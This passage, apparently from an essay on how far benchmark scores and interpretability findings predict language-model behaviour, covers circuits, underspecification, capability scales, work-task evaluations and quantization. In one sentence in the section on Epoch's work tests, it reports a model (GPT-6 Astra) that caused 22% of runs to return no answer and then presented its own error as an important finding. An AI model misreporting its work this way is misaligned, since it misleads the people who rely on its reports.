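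Rai and colleagues wrote several variants of each of four simple tasks and studied them in GPT-2 and two larger models, Llama and Qwen, with seven or eight billion parameters. One task gives a model a list of objects and boxes, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and asks what one of the boxes contains. The variants ask about the first object on the list, the second, and so on. The researchers found a circuit for each variant and then tested it on other variants of the same task.

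Only 43 of the 136 pairs of variants had circuits that each worked for the other variant. In 86 pairs, one circuit worked for both variants but the other didn't, and in seven pairs neither circuit worked for the other variant. For example, Qwen's circuit for the first object on the list scored 0.93 on questions about that object but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A score of 1 means that a circuit fully reproduces the model's behaviour, and 0 means that it does no better than a baseline.

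A single circuit for a whole task is not good evidence of a single mechanism either. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and searched for one circuit in Llama to cover both. The combined circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, but it consisted almost entirely of connections from the separate circuits for each task. The addition circuit scored below zero on boxes, and the boxes circuit scored 0.12 on addition.

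These results suggest different mechanisms but don't establish them, because different circuits can carry out the same computation. A model could use one set of components to find the first object and another to find the eighth, with both sets working in the same way. Where one circuit covers both variants and the other doesn't, the larger mechanism may include the smaller. The variation also depends on the task. In all three models, all the circuits for continuing a repeated sequence worked in both directions.

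The simplest way to find out whether Qwen will answer a question about the eighth object is to test it on such questions. The circuits matter more to someone who plans to disable part of the model. Removing the components Qwen needs for one variant of the task could leave its performance on another largely intact, and an average score over the whole task would hide this.

A model can also change its mechanism during training. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer networks to predict the next symbol in sequences made from ten symbols. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, a fixed set of probabilities for which symbol follows which. The training data came from a limited number of chains, and each network had to adapt to whichever one had produced the current sequence.

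A network can do this in two main ways. A *generalizing* network finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol in the sequence and bases its prediction on what came after them. A *memorizing* network identifies which training chain the sequence comes from and uses the probabilities it has stored for that chain. Both methods work on new sequences from the training chains, and memorizing needs fewer symbols to predict well, but only generalizing works on chains outside the training set.

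Networks memorized the chains when trained on few and learned to generalize when trained on many. With an intermediate number, a network could first learn to generalize and later switch to memorizing. During the switch, its errors on the training chains kept falling while it lost its ability to handle new ones, so its training performance alone would not have revealed the change.

Gibson and colleagues also analyze a simplified network, and their results suggest that the design used for memorizing can, under certain conditions, generalize as well as the usual generalizing design. If two networks with these different designs generalized equally well, an evaluator could ignore the difference when predicting their answers on new chains. The difference could still matter if a developer wanted to modify one of the networks.

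### What stays the same across training runs

Researchers can measure how much of a mechanism is due to chance by training the same model several times from different random starting values. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott used this method to study *1-back heads*, components that direct most of their attention to the previous word or word fragment. He examined nine versions of each of four Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

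In models of all four sizes, strong 1-back attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, when a model had processed around two billion words and word fragments. Its growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same model and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed it slightly earlier and more strongly. Its location varied much more than its timing. In the smallest model, for instance, the main 1-back heads appeared in the third layer in some versions and the fourth in others.

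Whether two models have "the same" mechanism depends partly on what we compare. Trott suggests five possibilities: what a component does, when it develops, where it is, how it interacts with other components, and what pattern its internal numbers form. Only the first seems strictly necessary to him. We can be fairly confident that another training run will produce 1-back heads, but if we choose which head to disable by its position, we may choose the wrong one.

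This is also a reason for caution about the circuit results, since two circuits with different components may differ only in location, like 1-back heads in different layers. But Trott measured where the heads attended and did not test what they contributed to the models' answers, so heads that look alike by this measure could still do different things.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words such as "lamb", which means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". In both the smallest and the largest of these four Pythia models, they found heads that connected the ambiguous word to the earlier word that indicated its meaning. Disabling these heads made the models worse at distinguishing the meanings, especially the smallest model.

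The larger model was already much better at this task, so this is not a comparison of equally capable models. But the two models' heads looked similar on the original sentences. The researchers then separated the clue from the ambiguous word in some sentences, as in "gaseous kind of atmosphere", and used a verb as the clue in others. After these changes, the small model's heads often failed to connect the clue to the ambiguous word, whereas several heads in the larger model still did.

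## Predicting performance on untested tasks

An evaluator who has tested a model on 1,000 legal questions may want to predict how it will do on more questions written in the same way, on a different legal task such as finding contradictions between two contracts, or in the daily work of a law firm. The label "legal reasoning" covers all three, but the score doesn't support the three predictions equally well. Even a small change to a task can matter. Some of the GPT-2 models that had mastered sequences of 25 rearrangements failed at 50.

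### New questions from the same source

Suppose the questions come from a large pool and the evaluator draws n of them at random. Let p be the proportion of the whole pool that the model would answer correctly. If n is reasonably large, then about 95% of the time the score will differ from p by no more than

2√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 1,000 questions and p = 0.84, this margin is 2.3 percentage points.

The formula does not depend on the model's mechanism. A model might use one method for every question or a different method for each topic. Either way, it would get some proportion of the pool right, and the test would estimate that proportion equally well.

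Random sampling would also have solved Kim's problem about jade, which arose because all the green samples were jadeite. If a tenth of the world's jade were nephrite, a random sample of 50 pieces would include no nephrite only about once in 200 attempts. If all 50 randomly sampled pieces were green, that would be good evidence that most jade is green, even for someone who didn't know that jade comprises two minerals.

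The estimate is unreliable if the model saw the questions during training, or if the evaluator chose the model because it did well on them. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) illustrates the effect of choosing by score. In one experiment, 1,000 copies of the language model BERT were trained separately to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Their test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points. Across all questions of this kind, the estimated standard deviation was only 0.21, so most of the variation was luck with the particular test questions. The copies that ranked in the top 15% on one set of questions beat the average by 0.09 points on another set. With a larger version of BERT, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the differences between those copies were real.

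Even a perfect estimate of p doesn't show which questions the model will get right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. Someone who knows only this average has to give every question the same chance of success, however easy or hard it is.

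The pool of questions may also be narrower than it looks. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that benchmark writers usually give each question a single wording. The simplest theory of human testing treats a score as a true value plus random error that averages out to zero. Language models don't fit this theory well, because rewording a question can change their answers systematically. A random sample of benchmark questions therefore supports predictions about questions worded as the benchmark's writers would word them, but not necessarily about the same questions as users would type them, which are a different population.

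### One hundred models with nearly the same score

Evaluators can't sample at random from all the tasks that a label such as "reasoning" covers, because nobody has a list of them. To predict success on a new task, they therefore need some reason to think that it resembles the tested ones in the relevant way. The score itself provides little reason to think so, as a well-known experiment shows.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and in the starting values of a small final component that gives the answer. On 9,815 new examples from the same source, MNLI, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. By the formula above, each score should be within about 0.7 points of the model's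 accuracy on the whole pool.

The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a diagnostic set with the same type of question that includes examples designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This often works on ordinary examples, but a model that uses it will conclude from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. Random guessing would score 50% on HANS.

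| Examples | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, same source as the training data | 83.6% | 84.8% | About 84% |
| HANS, where the shortcut gives the right answer | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| HANS, extra phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| HANS, passive sentence turned into an active one | 0% | 4% | 1% |

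The models had similar answers on MNLI as well as similar scores. On average, two models agreed on 93.1% of the examples, whereas they would have agreed on only about 72% if their mistakes had been independent. All 100 models were right on 6,526 examples and all were wrong on 526. So even similar answers on individual examples weren't good evidence that two models would handle swapped sentences alike.

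Practically every model failed on the passive sentences. An evaluator who had tested two or three models on them could have predicted how the rest would do, although the MNLI scores did not indicate these failures. But testing a few models on the swapped sentences would have shown mainly that the others were hard to predict.

Later research connected the variation to the models' internals. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among the 100 models. The more successful group used the grammar of the sentences, while the other treated each sentence roughly as an unordered collection of words. If we picture training as a walk downhill through a landscape where height represents error, the two groups ended up in different valleys. Sorting the models by valley gives almost the same groups as sorting them by their scores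 on the word-overlap examples. This is good evidence that the groups differ internally, though knowing a model's valley doesn't tell us what it computes.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) gave the general problem its name. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new examples from the same source as the training data but behave differently elsewhere.

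McCoy and colleagues contrast their models with people, who tend to arrive at similar rules of grammar even though they hear very different sentences as children. This similarity may be one reason we can learn a lot about a person from a short test. When we interpret the result, we rely on the grounds we already have for thinking that someone who passes will generalize as other people do. An evaluator needs separate grounds for thinking this about models.

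BERT is very small by current standards, and much larger models can presumably tell that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor." McCoy and colleagues suggested that training data covering more kinds of sentence would make models more consistent, and developers have since used far more varied data. But the problem remains for cases that the new data don't settle.

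### Looking behind the average

A detailed record of a model's successes and failures supports better predictions than its average score. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, recommend plotting a model's success rate against task difficulty. Suppose a test is half easy and half hard, and two models both score 70%. The first gets 95% of the easy questions and 45% of the hard ones, while the second gets 70% of each. If the next test contains only hard questions, we should expect the first model to score 45% and the second 70%.

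Zhou and colleagues tested two real models that probably differ in a similar way. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored 68.3% on their questions, and a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by distillation scored 69.8%. Across the 15 models they tested, knowledge depended mostly on size, whereas reasoning improved greatly in models that write out intermediate steps, as the DeepSeek model does. An evaluator should therefore expect Llama to do better on a history quiz and the DeepSeek model on logic puzzles.

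*Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, also takes account of which questions a model answers correctly. In its simplest common form, as Jo and Wilson present it, the probability of a correct answer is

σ(aθ − b)

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two models that each get 70 questions out of 100 right can receive different estimates of θ, because success on a question with a high a counts for more. Jo and Wilson stress that an evaluator who reports θ and one who reports an average are using different theories of what a capability is, and should say which.

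Evaluators using this method normally estimate a and b for a question from many models' answers to it, so they have no values for predicting performance on a question that no model has answered.

Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by describing what a question requires before any model attempts it. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and identifying relevant information, each from 0 to 5 or above. For example, a puzzle in which Sally looks for a marble that Anne has secretly moved may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. One of the scales measures how unusual a question is and another measures how much work it involves, because these affect success without requiring a different skill. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

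A language model used the scales to rate the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The researchers ran 15 models on the questions and defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. We should expect the model to fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is 2.

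Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical predictor for each model that converts a question's 19 numbers into a probability of success. They judged the predictors partly by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got right has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does forecasting the model's average score for every question. For comparison, they trained a language model to forecast success directly from the text of the questions.

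| Questions to predict | AUROC using demands | Typical gap between forecast and actual success rates | AUROC using the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points | Fell sharply |

A description of what tasks demand can support fairly good predictions about tasks the predictor wasn't trained on. Because the scales don't refer to mechanisms, this success counts against a strong version of Kim's argument, the claim that functional descriptions are useless for prediction unless we know what realizes them.

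These results are compatible with a more modest version of the argument, because each predictor was trained on a single model's answers. Each is in effect a separate psychology for one model, of the kind Kim recommended for species. Such predictors can forecast well even if no single law connecting demands with success holds for all the models.

The forecasts were also less robust on new benchmarks for models that write out their reasoning, which are the ones that most resemble current models. AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions and gaps in the combinations of demands that their benchmarks cover. They expect better coverage to reverse the drop, but this is still a hypothesis.

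Their scales also show that some benchmarks fit their labels loosely. One set of civil service examination questions is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but the questions also make considerable demands on most of the other scales. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty in that skill. A high score on one of these would be weak evidence about performance on harder problems involving time, even if every model solved such problems by the same mechanism.

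### Why scores tend to rise together

Models that score high on one benchmark often score high on others, which gives evaluators another reason to predict one score from another. Zhou and colleagues found that the oldest models have very low abilities in every area measured and the newest have the highest. The research group Epoch AI relies on this tendency when it combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 for software engineering.

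These subject scores are close to the overall scores, but in software engineering the model with the lower overall score has the higher subject score. Someone choosing a model to write programs would have done better to ignore the overall score.

When scores on different tasks rise and fall together, statisticians describe them with a *common factor*, a single quantity that accounts for much of the variation between test-takers. The factor summarizes differences between models, and those differences can be correlated even if nothing connects the corresponding mechanisms within any model. The factor therefore need not be a general ability that every capable model has inside it.

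Suppose that every model has one mechanism for arithmetic and a separate one for legal questions, and that more training improves both. A small model scores 40% on arithmetic and 45% on law, a medium one scores 60% and 65%, and a large one scores 80% and 85%. The scores are perfectly correlated, and a single factor, the amount of training, accounts for all the variation. If a developer trains another model on arithmetic alone and it scores 80% on arithmetic, the pattern predicts 85% on law, but that prediction will almost certainly be wrong.

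Psychologists have argued about this inference for a century. Dhar and colleagues trace debates over general intelligence to a dispute between Charles Spearman and Godfrey Thomson. Spearman inferred a general mental ability from the correlations between people's scores on different tests. Thomson replied that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on many small, independent abilities and different tests had some of those abilities in common.

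A common factor can also hide different mechanisms for a single task. In one theory that Jo and Wilson discuss, any one of several skills can be enough to answer a question. A test-taker with at least one of these skills answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip, and a test-taker with none answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess. Someone with only the first skill and someone with only the second are therefore equally likely to answer any question of this type correctly. In Kim's terms, the questions measure the disjunctive property of having one skill or the other.

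Evaluators can still use a common factor for prediction if the next model comes from the same population as the earlier ones and the next benchmark resembles those already used. Zhou and colleagues warn that the factors researchers extract depend strongly on which models and benchmarks they include. For example, distilled models can combine strong reasoning with limited knowledge, so including them weakens the correlation between reasoning and knowledge that held when all the good reasoners were very large.

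Dhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators should stop looking for an inner property called intelligence and measure how broadly a model succeeds. As evidence, they present charts showing that models that score higher on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, don't always score higher on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. This evidence is suggestive, but people may prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

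One proposed measure is a model's average performance across all the tasks in an environment. Testing the model on a random sample of those tasks would support predictions about the others, just as sampling questions does for a single test. A business could do this with its own work by keeping a list of jobs and picking some at random, but no one can do it for "reasoning" in general.

### From benchmarks to work

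Epoch has compared its index with tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Even the two models at the top of the index fell short, so a top position on the index did not mean that a model could replace an employee at these tasks.

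The result shows that success on benchmarks did not fully carry over to Epoch's tasks, but it doesn't explain why. Mechanisms that succeed on benchmarks may fail on longer or less tidy jobs. Alternatively, the index combines many subjects, so it can hide a weakness that matters for Epoch's work. Developers might also have trained the models on material closer to the benchmarks. Or the models might be capable of better work but not have been "trying", in Harding and Sharadin's sense, to meet Epoch's standard. In that case, clearer instructions should narrow the gap.

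The choice of tasks may also have played a part. An earlier round, in October, had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a single task could have changed a simple average by up to nine points. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65% in that round, although Astra was slightly ahead on the index.

Hong and colleagues argue that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to how well models perform at work, partly because developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks and partly because benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade. In Epoch's test, models generally did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' answers, and 22%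 of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

If benchmarks consist mainly of tasks that are easy to grade, adding more of them won't tell us much about the open-ended ones.

The result of a test of professional work also depends on which fields it covers. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, and named GPT-6.2 Astra the overall winner. They chose fields where they expected advanced models to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate. A different choice of fields might have produced a different winner, because the label "real work" covers many populations of tasks.

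Kan and colleagues nevertheless found Astra weak at software engineering, where the previous version had also trailed Fable on Epoch's index. The narrower label predicted this weakness better than the overall score did, although one case can't establish a rule.

The scoring method also matters. Epoch scores a model's work by the percentage of requirements it meets, and Hong and colleagues point out that work scoring 65% would still have to be revised or rejected. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses a stricter measure for freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. A project counts as a success only if human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%.

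Suppose a job has ten requirements, and a model meets each one independently with a probability of 65%. It will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. If the probability is 90%, it will meet all ten about 35% of the time. Real requirements are rarely independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why someone who needs finished work can't estimate the chance of getting it from the average share of requirements met alone.

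The set of tasks changes too. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators keep removing tasks once models can do them, the average over the remaining tasks will understate how much of the original work the models can do.

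## Predicting the effects of interventions

Developers often change a model after testing it. They may train it further on new material (*fine-tuning*), compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or rewrite its instructions. A score that predicted the original model's answers well can predict the changed model's answers poorly. This happened with the Pizza network after Zhong and colleagues reduced it to three circles. Doctors face a similar difficulty when they can use a measurement to predict who will fall ill but not what changing the measured quantity would achieve.

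### Two ways to have medium cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine a population in which total cholesterol has two components. High LDL cholesterol tends to cause heart disease, and high HDL cholesterol tends to prevent it. A person's total is medium if one component is high and the other is low. They then change the example so that the risk of heart disease depends only on the total:

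| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk in the original example | Risk in the changed example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% | 10% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% | 30% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% | 30% |
| High | High | High | 30% | 80% |

In this population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, and the two are unrelated, so most people with a medium total have it because of high LDL. In the original example, about 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease, compared with 48% of the whole population. A medium total is therefore a useful warning sign as long as nobody intervenes.

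A doctor can't use the 61% to predict a patient's risk after setting their total cholesterol to medium. The risk would be 10% if the doctor did it with high HDL and low LDL, and 80% with low HDL and high LDL. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation *ambiguous*. They think that, without further information, the most informative forecast gives both figures. A forecaster could also assign a probability to each combination, or say that the answer is unknown. A randomized trial wouldn't reveal the ambiguity, because it would produce a single figure for whichever drug or diet the researchers had used, with no sign that another drug might have the opposite effect.

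In the changed example, a medium total means a 30% risk of heart disease whichever component is high, so the effect on heart disease is *determinate*. The same manipulation is still ambiguous for another disease, which affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL. A variable can therefore be a good guide to an intervention's effect on one outcome and a bad guide to its effect on another.

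According to *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), studies of total cholesterol often have conflicting results, which suggests that researchers should not have merged LDL and HDL into one variable.

### Versions of a treatment

Statisticians who estimate the effects of treatments usually assume this problem away. They assume that a treatment has no versions that would lead to different outcomes for the same patient. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, discuss an operation that any of several surgeons might perform. Let Y(a, k) be the outcome for a patient who receives treatment a in version k, such as surgery by surgeon number 2. The versions do no harm to the analysis if

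Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′)

for every patient and every pair of versions. The surgeons can use different techniques, as long as each patient would fare equally well with any of them. As with cholesterol, the condition may hold for one outcome and fail for another. The choice of surgeon might make no difference to survival but affect the size of the scar.

When the condition fails, researchers can treat each surgeon's operation as a separate treatment or estimate an average effect across surgeons. VanderWeele and Hernan defend the average for some purposes. It may be what matters most to a patient who can't choose the surgeon. It also matters to a health service, because the best surgeon can't perform every operation.

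An average of this kind depends on how often each version occurs. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with two cheap insurance plans. Claims succeed 90% of the time under one plan and 10% of the time under the other, so the effect of buying a cheap plan depends on which one the customer buys. One company sells four of the better plans for every one of the worse, and a rival sells them in the opposite proportion. A customer with a cheap plan therefore has a 74% chance of a successful claim at the first company and a 26% chance at its rival.

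Xia and Bareinboim propose treating a broad category that covers such different cases as a probability distribution over them. Someone who knows where the customer bought the plan can then still use the category "cheap plan".

### Realization independence

Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, sets a similar condition for higher-level causes. An enormous number of molecular arrangements would give a gas the same temperature. Temperature counts as a cause of pressure only if all or almost all of these arrangements lead to the same pressure, or at least to the same probabilities of different pressures. Woodward calls such an effect *realization-independent*. Unlike the effect of temperature on pressure, the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease in the original example is not realization-independent.

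Woodward's condition answers Kim's argument that a property with heterogeneous realizers breaks up into several kinds, but only for some effects. For example, physicists can predict how heating a gas will change its pressure without knowing which of countless possible arrangements its molecules have. When an effect varies with the realizer, the condition supports Kim's conclusion instead. Woodward considers multiple realization compatible with either result, so it doesn't settle the matter by itself.

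In *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation*, Rellihan (2024) argues that functional properties fail Woodward's tests, and that this reinforces Kim's conclusion. One test is a version of the condition about realizers, which Rellihan thinks makes Kim's idea of causal similarity precise. The other requires a cause to be distinct from its effects. If pain is by definition a state that causes wincing, it may not be distinct enough from wincing to be its cause.

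A cause must be distinct from its effect, so six-digit addition can't cause a model to get six-digit sums right, since any model with that capability gets them right by definition. But the capability can have other effects. Suppose a shop uses a model to add up its invoices. Giving the model six-digit addition would make the totals correct whether it carried, looked ahead or used a table, so this effect is realization-independent. The effect on the shop's electricity bill might depend on the method, since the three methods could require different amounts of computation. Even if Rellihan is right about functional properties in general, an evaluator can still ask whether a particular capability has the same effect on a particular outcome however it is realized.

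### Changing a capability or changing a model

*Intervening on a capability* means training a model so that the capability itself improves or declines. As with changing someone's total cholesterol, there may be several ways to do this. A developer could raise a bracket-matching score to 99% by teaching a model to count brackets or by teaching it to check nesting. A program that relied on the model to reject strings such as "())(" would work only if the model had learned to check nesting. The order of training tasks can also affect which method a model learns. For example, models trained first on the odd-or-even task learned a different way to track swaps.

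*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires modellers to specify how someone would carry out an intervention on a variable such as total cholesterol. If the diets doctors prescribe all have similar effects on LDL and HDL, total cholesterol becomes a better guide to what a diet will do. Likewise, developers could predict the effects of "improving reasoning" more reliably if they specified a single training method.

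Giving a model a new capability always changes what it computes, just as heating a gas always changes how its molecules move. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, rejects the demand that a clean experiment change the capability and leave the mechanism alone, because it would imply that higher-level variables have no effects.

*Intervening on a model that has the capability* is different. If an engineer compresses several models with the same score, compression is like a medical treatment and the models are like patients. Even if the engineer compresses every model in exactly the same way, the models could respond differently, as patients do. Similarly, fine-tuning on a few misordered strings could greatly change a counting model's answers but leave a nesting model's answers unchanged.

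A new prompt is also an intervention on the model, and it can lower a score without removing the capability. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model may have stopped "trying" to do the task.

Engineers can also *steer* a model by altering its internal values while it runs, but a steering technique might not transfer from one model to another. Among the invented addition models, the carrying model and the look-ahead model both have an internal value for whether a carry reaches each column. The table model has no such value to alter. Suppose the first two are adding 195 and 104, which makes 299 with no carries, and an engineer changes the value for the tens column to "carry". Both models now compute 9 + 0 + 1 in that column and write 0. The carrying model passes a carry on to the hundreds column and outputs 309. The look-ahead model works out the hundreds column from the original digits,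 finds no carry, and outputs 209.

An engineer who had tried the technique only on carrying models would therefore wrongly predict its effect on the look-ahead model, even though the two models have the same score and register the same information about carries.

Tsuboi and Sugawara (2025), in *言語モデルのふるまいと多重実現* ("The Behaviour of Language Models and Multiple Realization"), examine the more ambitious step of applying findings about language models to people. They discuss an experiment on how models learn which verbs have a passive form. The experimenters removed many passive uses of certain verbs from a model's training text, measured the effect on its judgements, and suggested that people might learn in a similar way. Tsuboi and Sugawara reply that if people and models produce the behaviour in importantly different ways, a cause found in models need not be a cause in people.

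On one proposal, researchers should defend the inference by showing that the differences don't meet Polger and Shapiro's conditions for multiple realization, for example because they are mere individual variation, like the difference between corkscrews with handles of 10 and 15 centimetres. This defence seems too weak for predictions about interventions. Both corkscrews pull corks in the same way, but sawing eight centimetres off each handle would probably leave only the longer one usable.

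Even models with the same mechanism can respond differently to an intervention. Suppose two models both add by carrying. One represents "no carry" and "carry" by internal values of 0 and 1, and the other by 0.48 and 0.52. If compression rounds these values to one decimal place, 0 and 1 stay the same, but 0.48 and 0.52 both become 0.5, so the second model loses the distinction. *Autonomy generalised* describes this sort of partial independence, in which some lower-level details matter and others don't. Knowing that a model carries is enough to predict its sums, but predicting the effect of compression also requires knowing which values it uses to represent the carry.

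### Compression in real models

Engineers usually compress language models by *quantization*, which means storing their internal numbers less precisely. Each number often starts at 16 bits, which engineers may reduce to 8, 4 or even 3.

Models often respond alike to mild compression. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, compressed five models from the Llama and Qwen families in five ways and tested them on 9,700 examples, many with very long inputs. The two 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than one percentage point on average. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that every model in the study performed about as well as the original when compressed with 8-bit versions of two methods. An evaluator could have forecast the effect on most of these models well from the results for the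 others. There were exceptions, such as an 11.1-point drop for Llama-3.1 70B on a test about whole books under one 8-bit method, without a similar drop on tests of finding facts in long texts.

The effects of stronger compression varied more. In the experiments by Mekala and colleagues, a 4-bit method called BNB-nf4 lowered scores by 6.9 points on average. On a test of finding facts in long texts in 26 languages, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 points with this method, while Qwen-2.5 72B gained 0.6. This is direct evidence that models of similar size can respond very differently, but only indirect evidence about models with similar scores, because the researchers did not match models by their original scores.

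*Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast at 8 bits. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B kept nearly all their accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B lost up to 57.4%. But the Llama and Qwen models were quantized with GPTQ, whereas the GPT-OSS model came in another format, which its makers may have calibrated only on English. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the quantization method.

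The best version of a treatment can also depend on the outcome. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares three 4-bit quantization methods. On one 7-billion-parameter model, AutoRound lowered average accuracy by 0.80 points, AWQ by 2.53 and GPTQ by 3.39. But across the study, AWQ and GPTQ preserved or improved the consistency of the language in which models wrote their reasoning more often than AutoRound did.

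An intervention can change one model's scores by different amounts on two tests of what looks like the same capability, such as common-sense reasoning in Swahili. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) reports that compression lowered Qwen 3.5 4B's score by 1 point on common-sense questions originally written in Swahili and by 11.65 points on questions translated into Swahili.

*Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) provides evidence about whether an intervention that works in one model also works in another. Compression to 3 bits lowered English accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 64.7% to 41.8% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 55.5% to 39.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers then applied the same kind of repair to both models. It raised accuracy in all eight of the other languages they tested, so its benefits did transfer, but they were smaller in Llama:

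| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lost accuracy recovered, average of eight languages | 28% | 17% |
| Gain in Chinese | 9.1 points | 1.1 points |
| Share of lost perplexity recovered | 63% | 69% |

*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text. The repair worked slightly better in Llama by this measure, so someone relying on perplexity would have expected Llama to recover more of its accuracy too. The researchers look for an explanation in where each network was most damaged, which neither accuracy nor perplexity measures.

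These studies compare models' responses to compression without identifying the algorithms the models use. The different responses might come from different mechanisms or from details like the 0.48 and 0.52 in the addition example. The Clock and Pizza networks are better evidence that mechanism matters, because Zhong and colleagues knew how each network worked and both networks began with perfect scores.

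### An average that fits no model

Suppose that A-models and B-models all score 90% on a test, and that compression costs every A-model 2 points and every B-model 30. If half the models are of each type, the mean loss is

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 30 = 16 points

If nine in ten are A-models, it is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 points

No model loses 16 points or 4.8 points. After compression, the A-models score 88% and the B-models score 60%, whatever the mix.

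A company that accepts losses of up to 5 points might approve the compression because the average loss is 4.8 points, but one in ten of its models would lose 30. A small pilot might not reveal the problem. If the company first compresses five models chosen at random from the 90 to 10 mix, there is a 59% chance that all five will be A-models and lose 2 points each. With 20 models, the chance is still 12%.

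The mean is the right figure when only the total matters, as it was for the health service with many surgeons. Suppose a company runs 1,000 of these models, and each answers 100 questions a day like those on the test. If the mix of mechanisms stays the same, the company should expect about 4,800 more mistakes a day in total after compression.

Someone responsible for a single model would do better to compress it and test it again. If that isn't possible, they could forecast both outcomes, as Spirtes and Scheines recommend for cholesterol. The forecast would be a loss of 2 points with probability 0.9 and a loss of 30 with probability 0.1. Finding out the model's mechanism would narrow this to one outcome, but its original score doesn't help, because both types of model scored 90%.

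## Predicting future models

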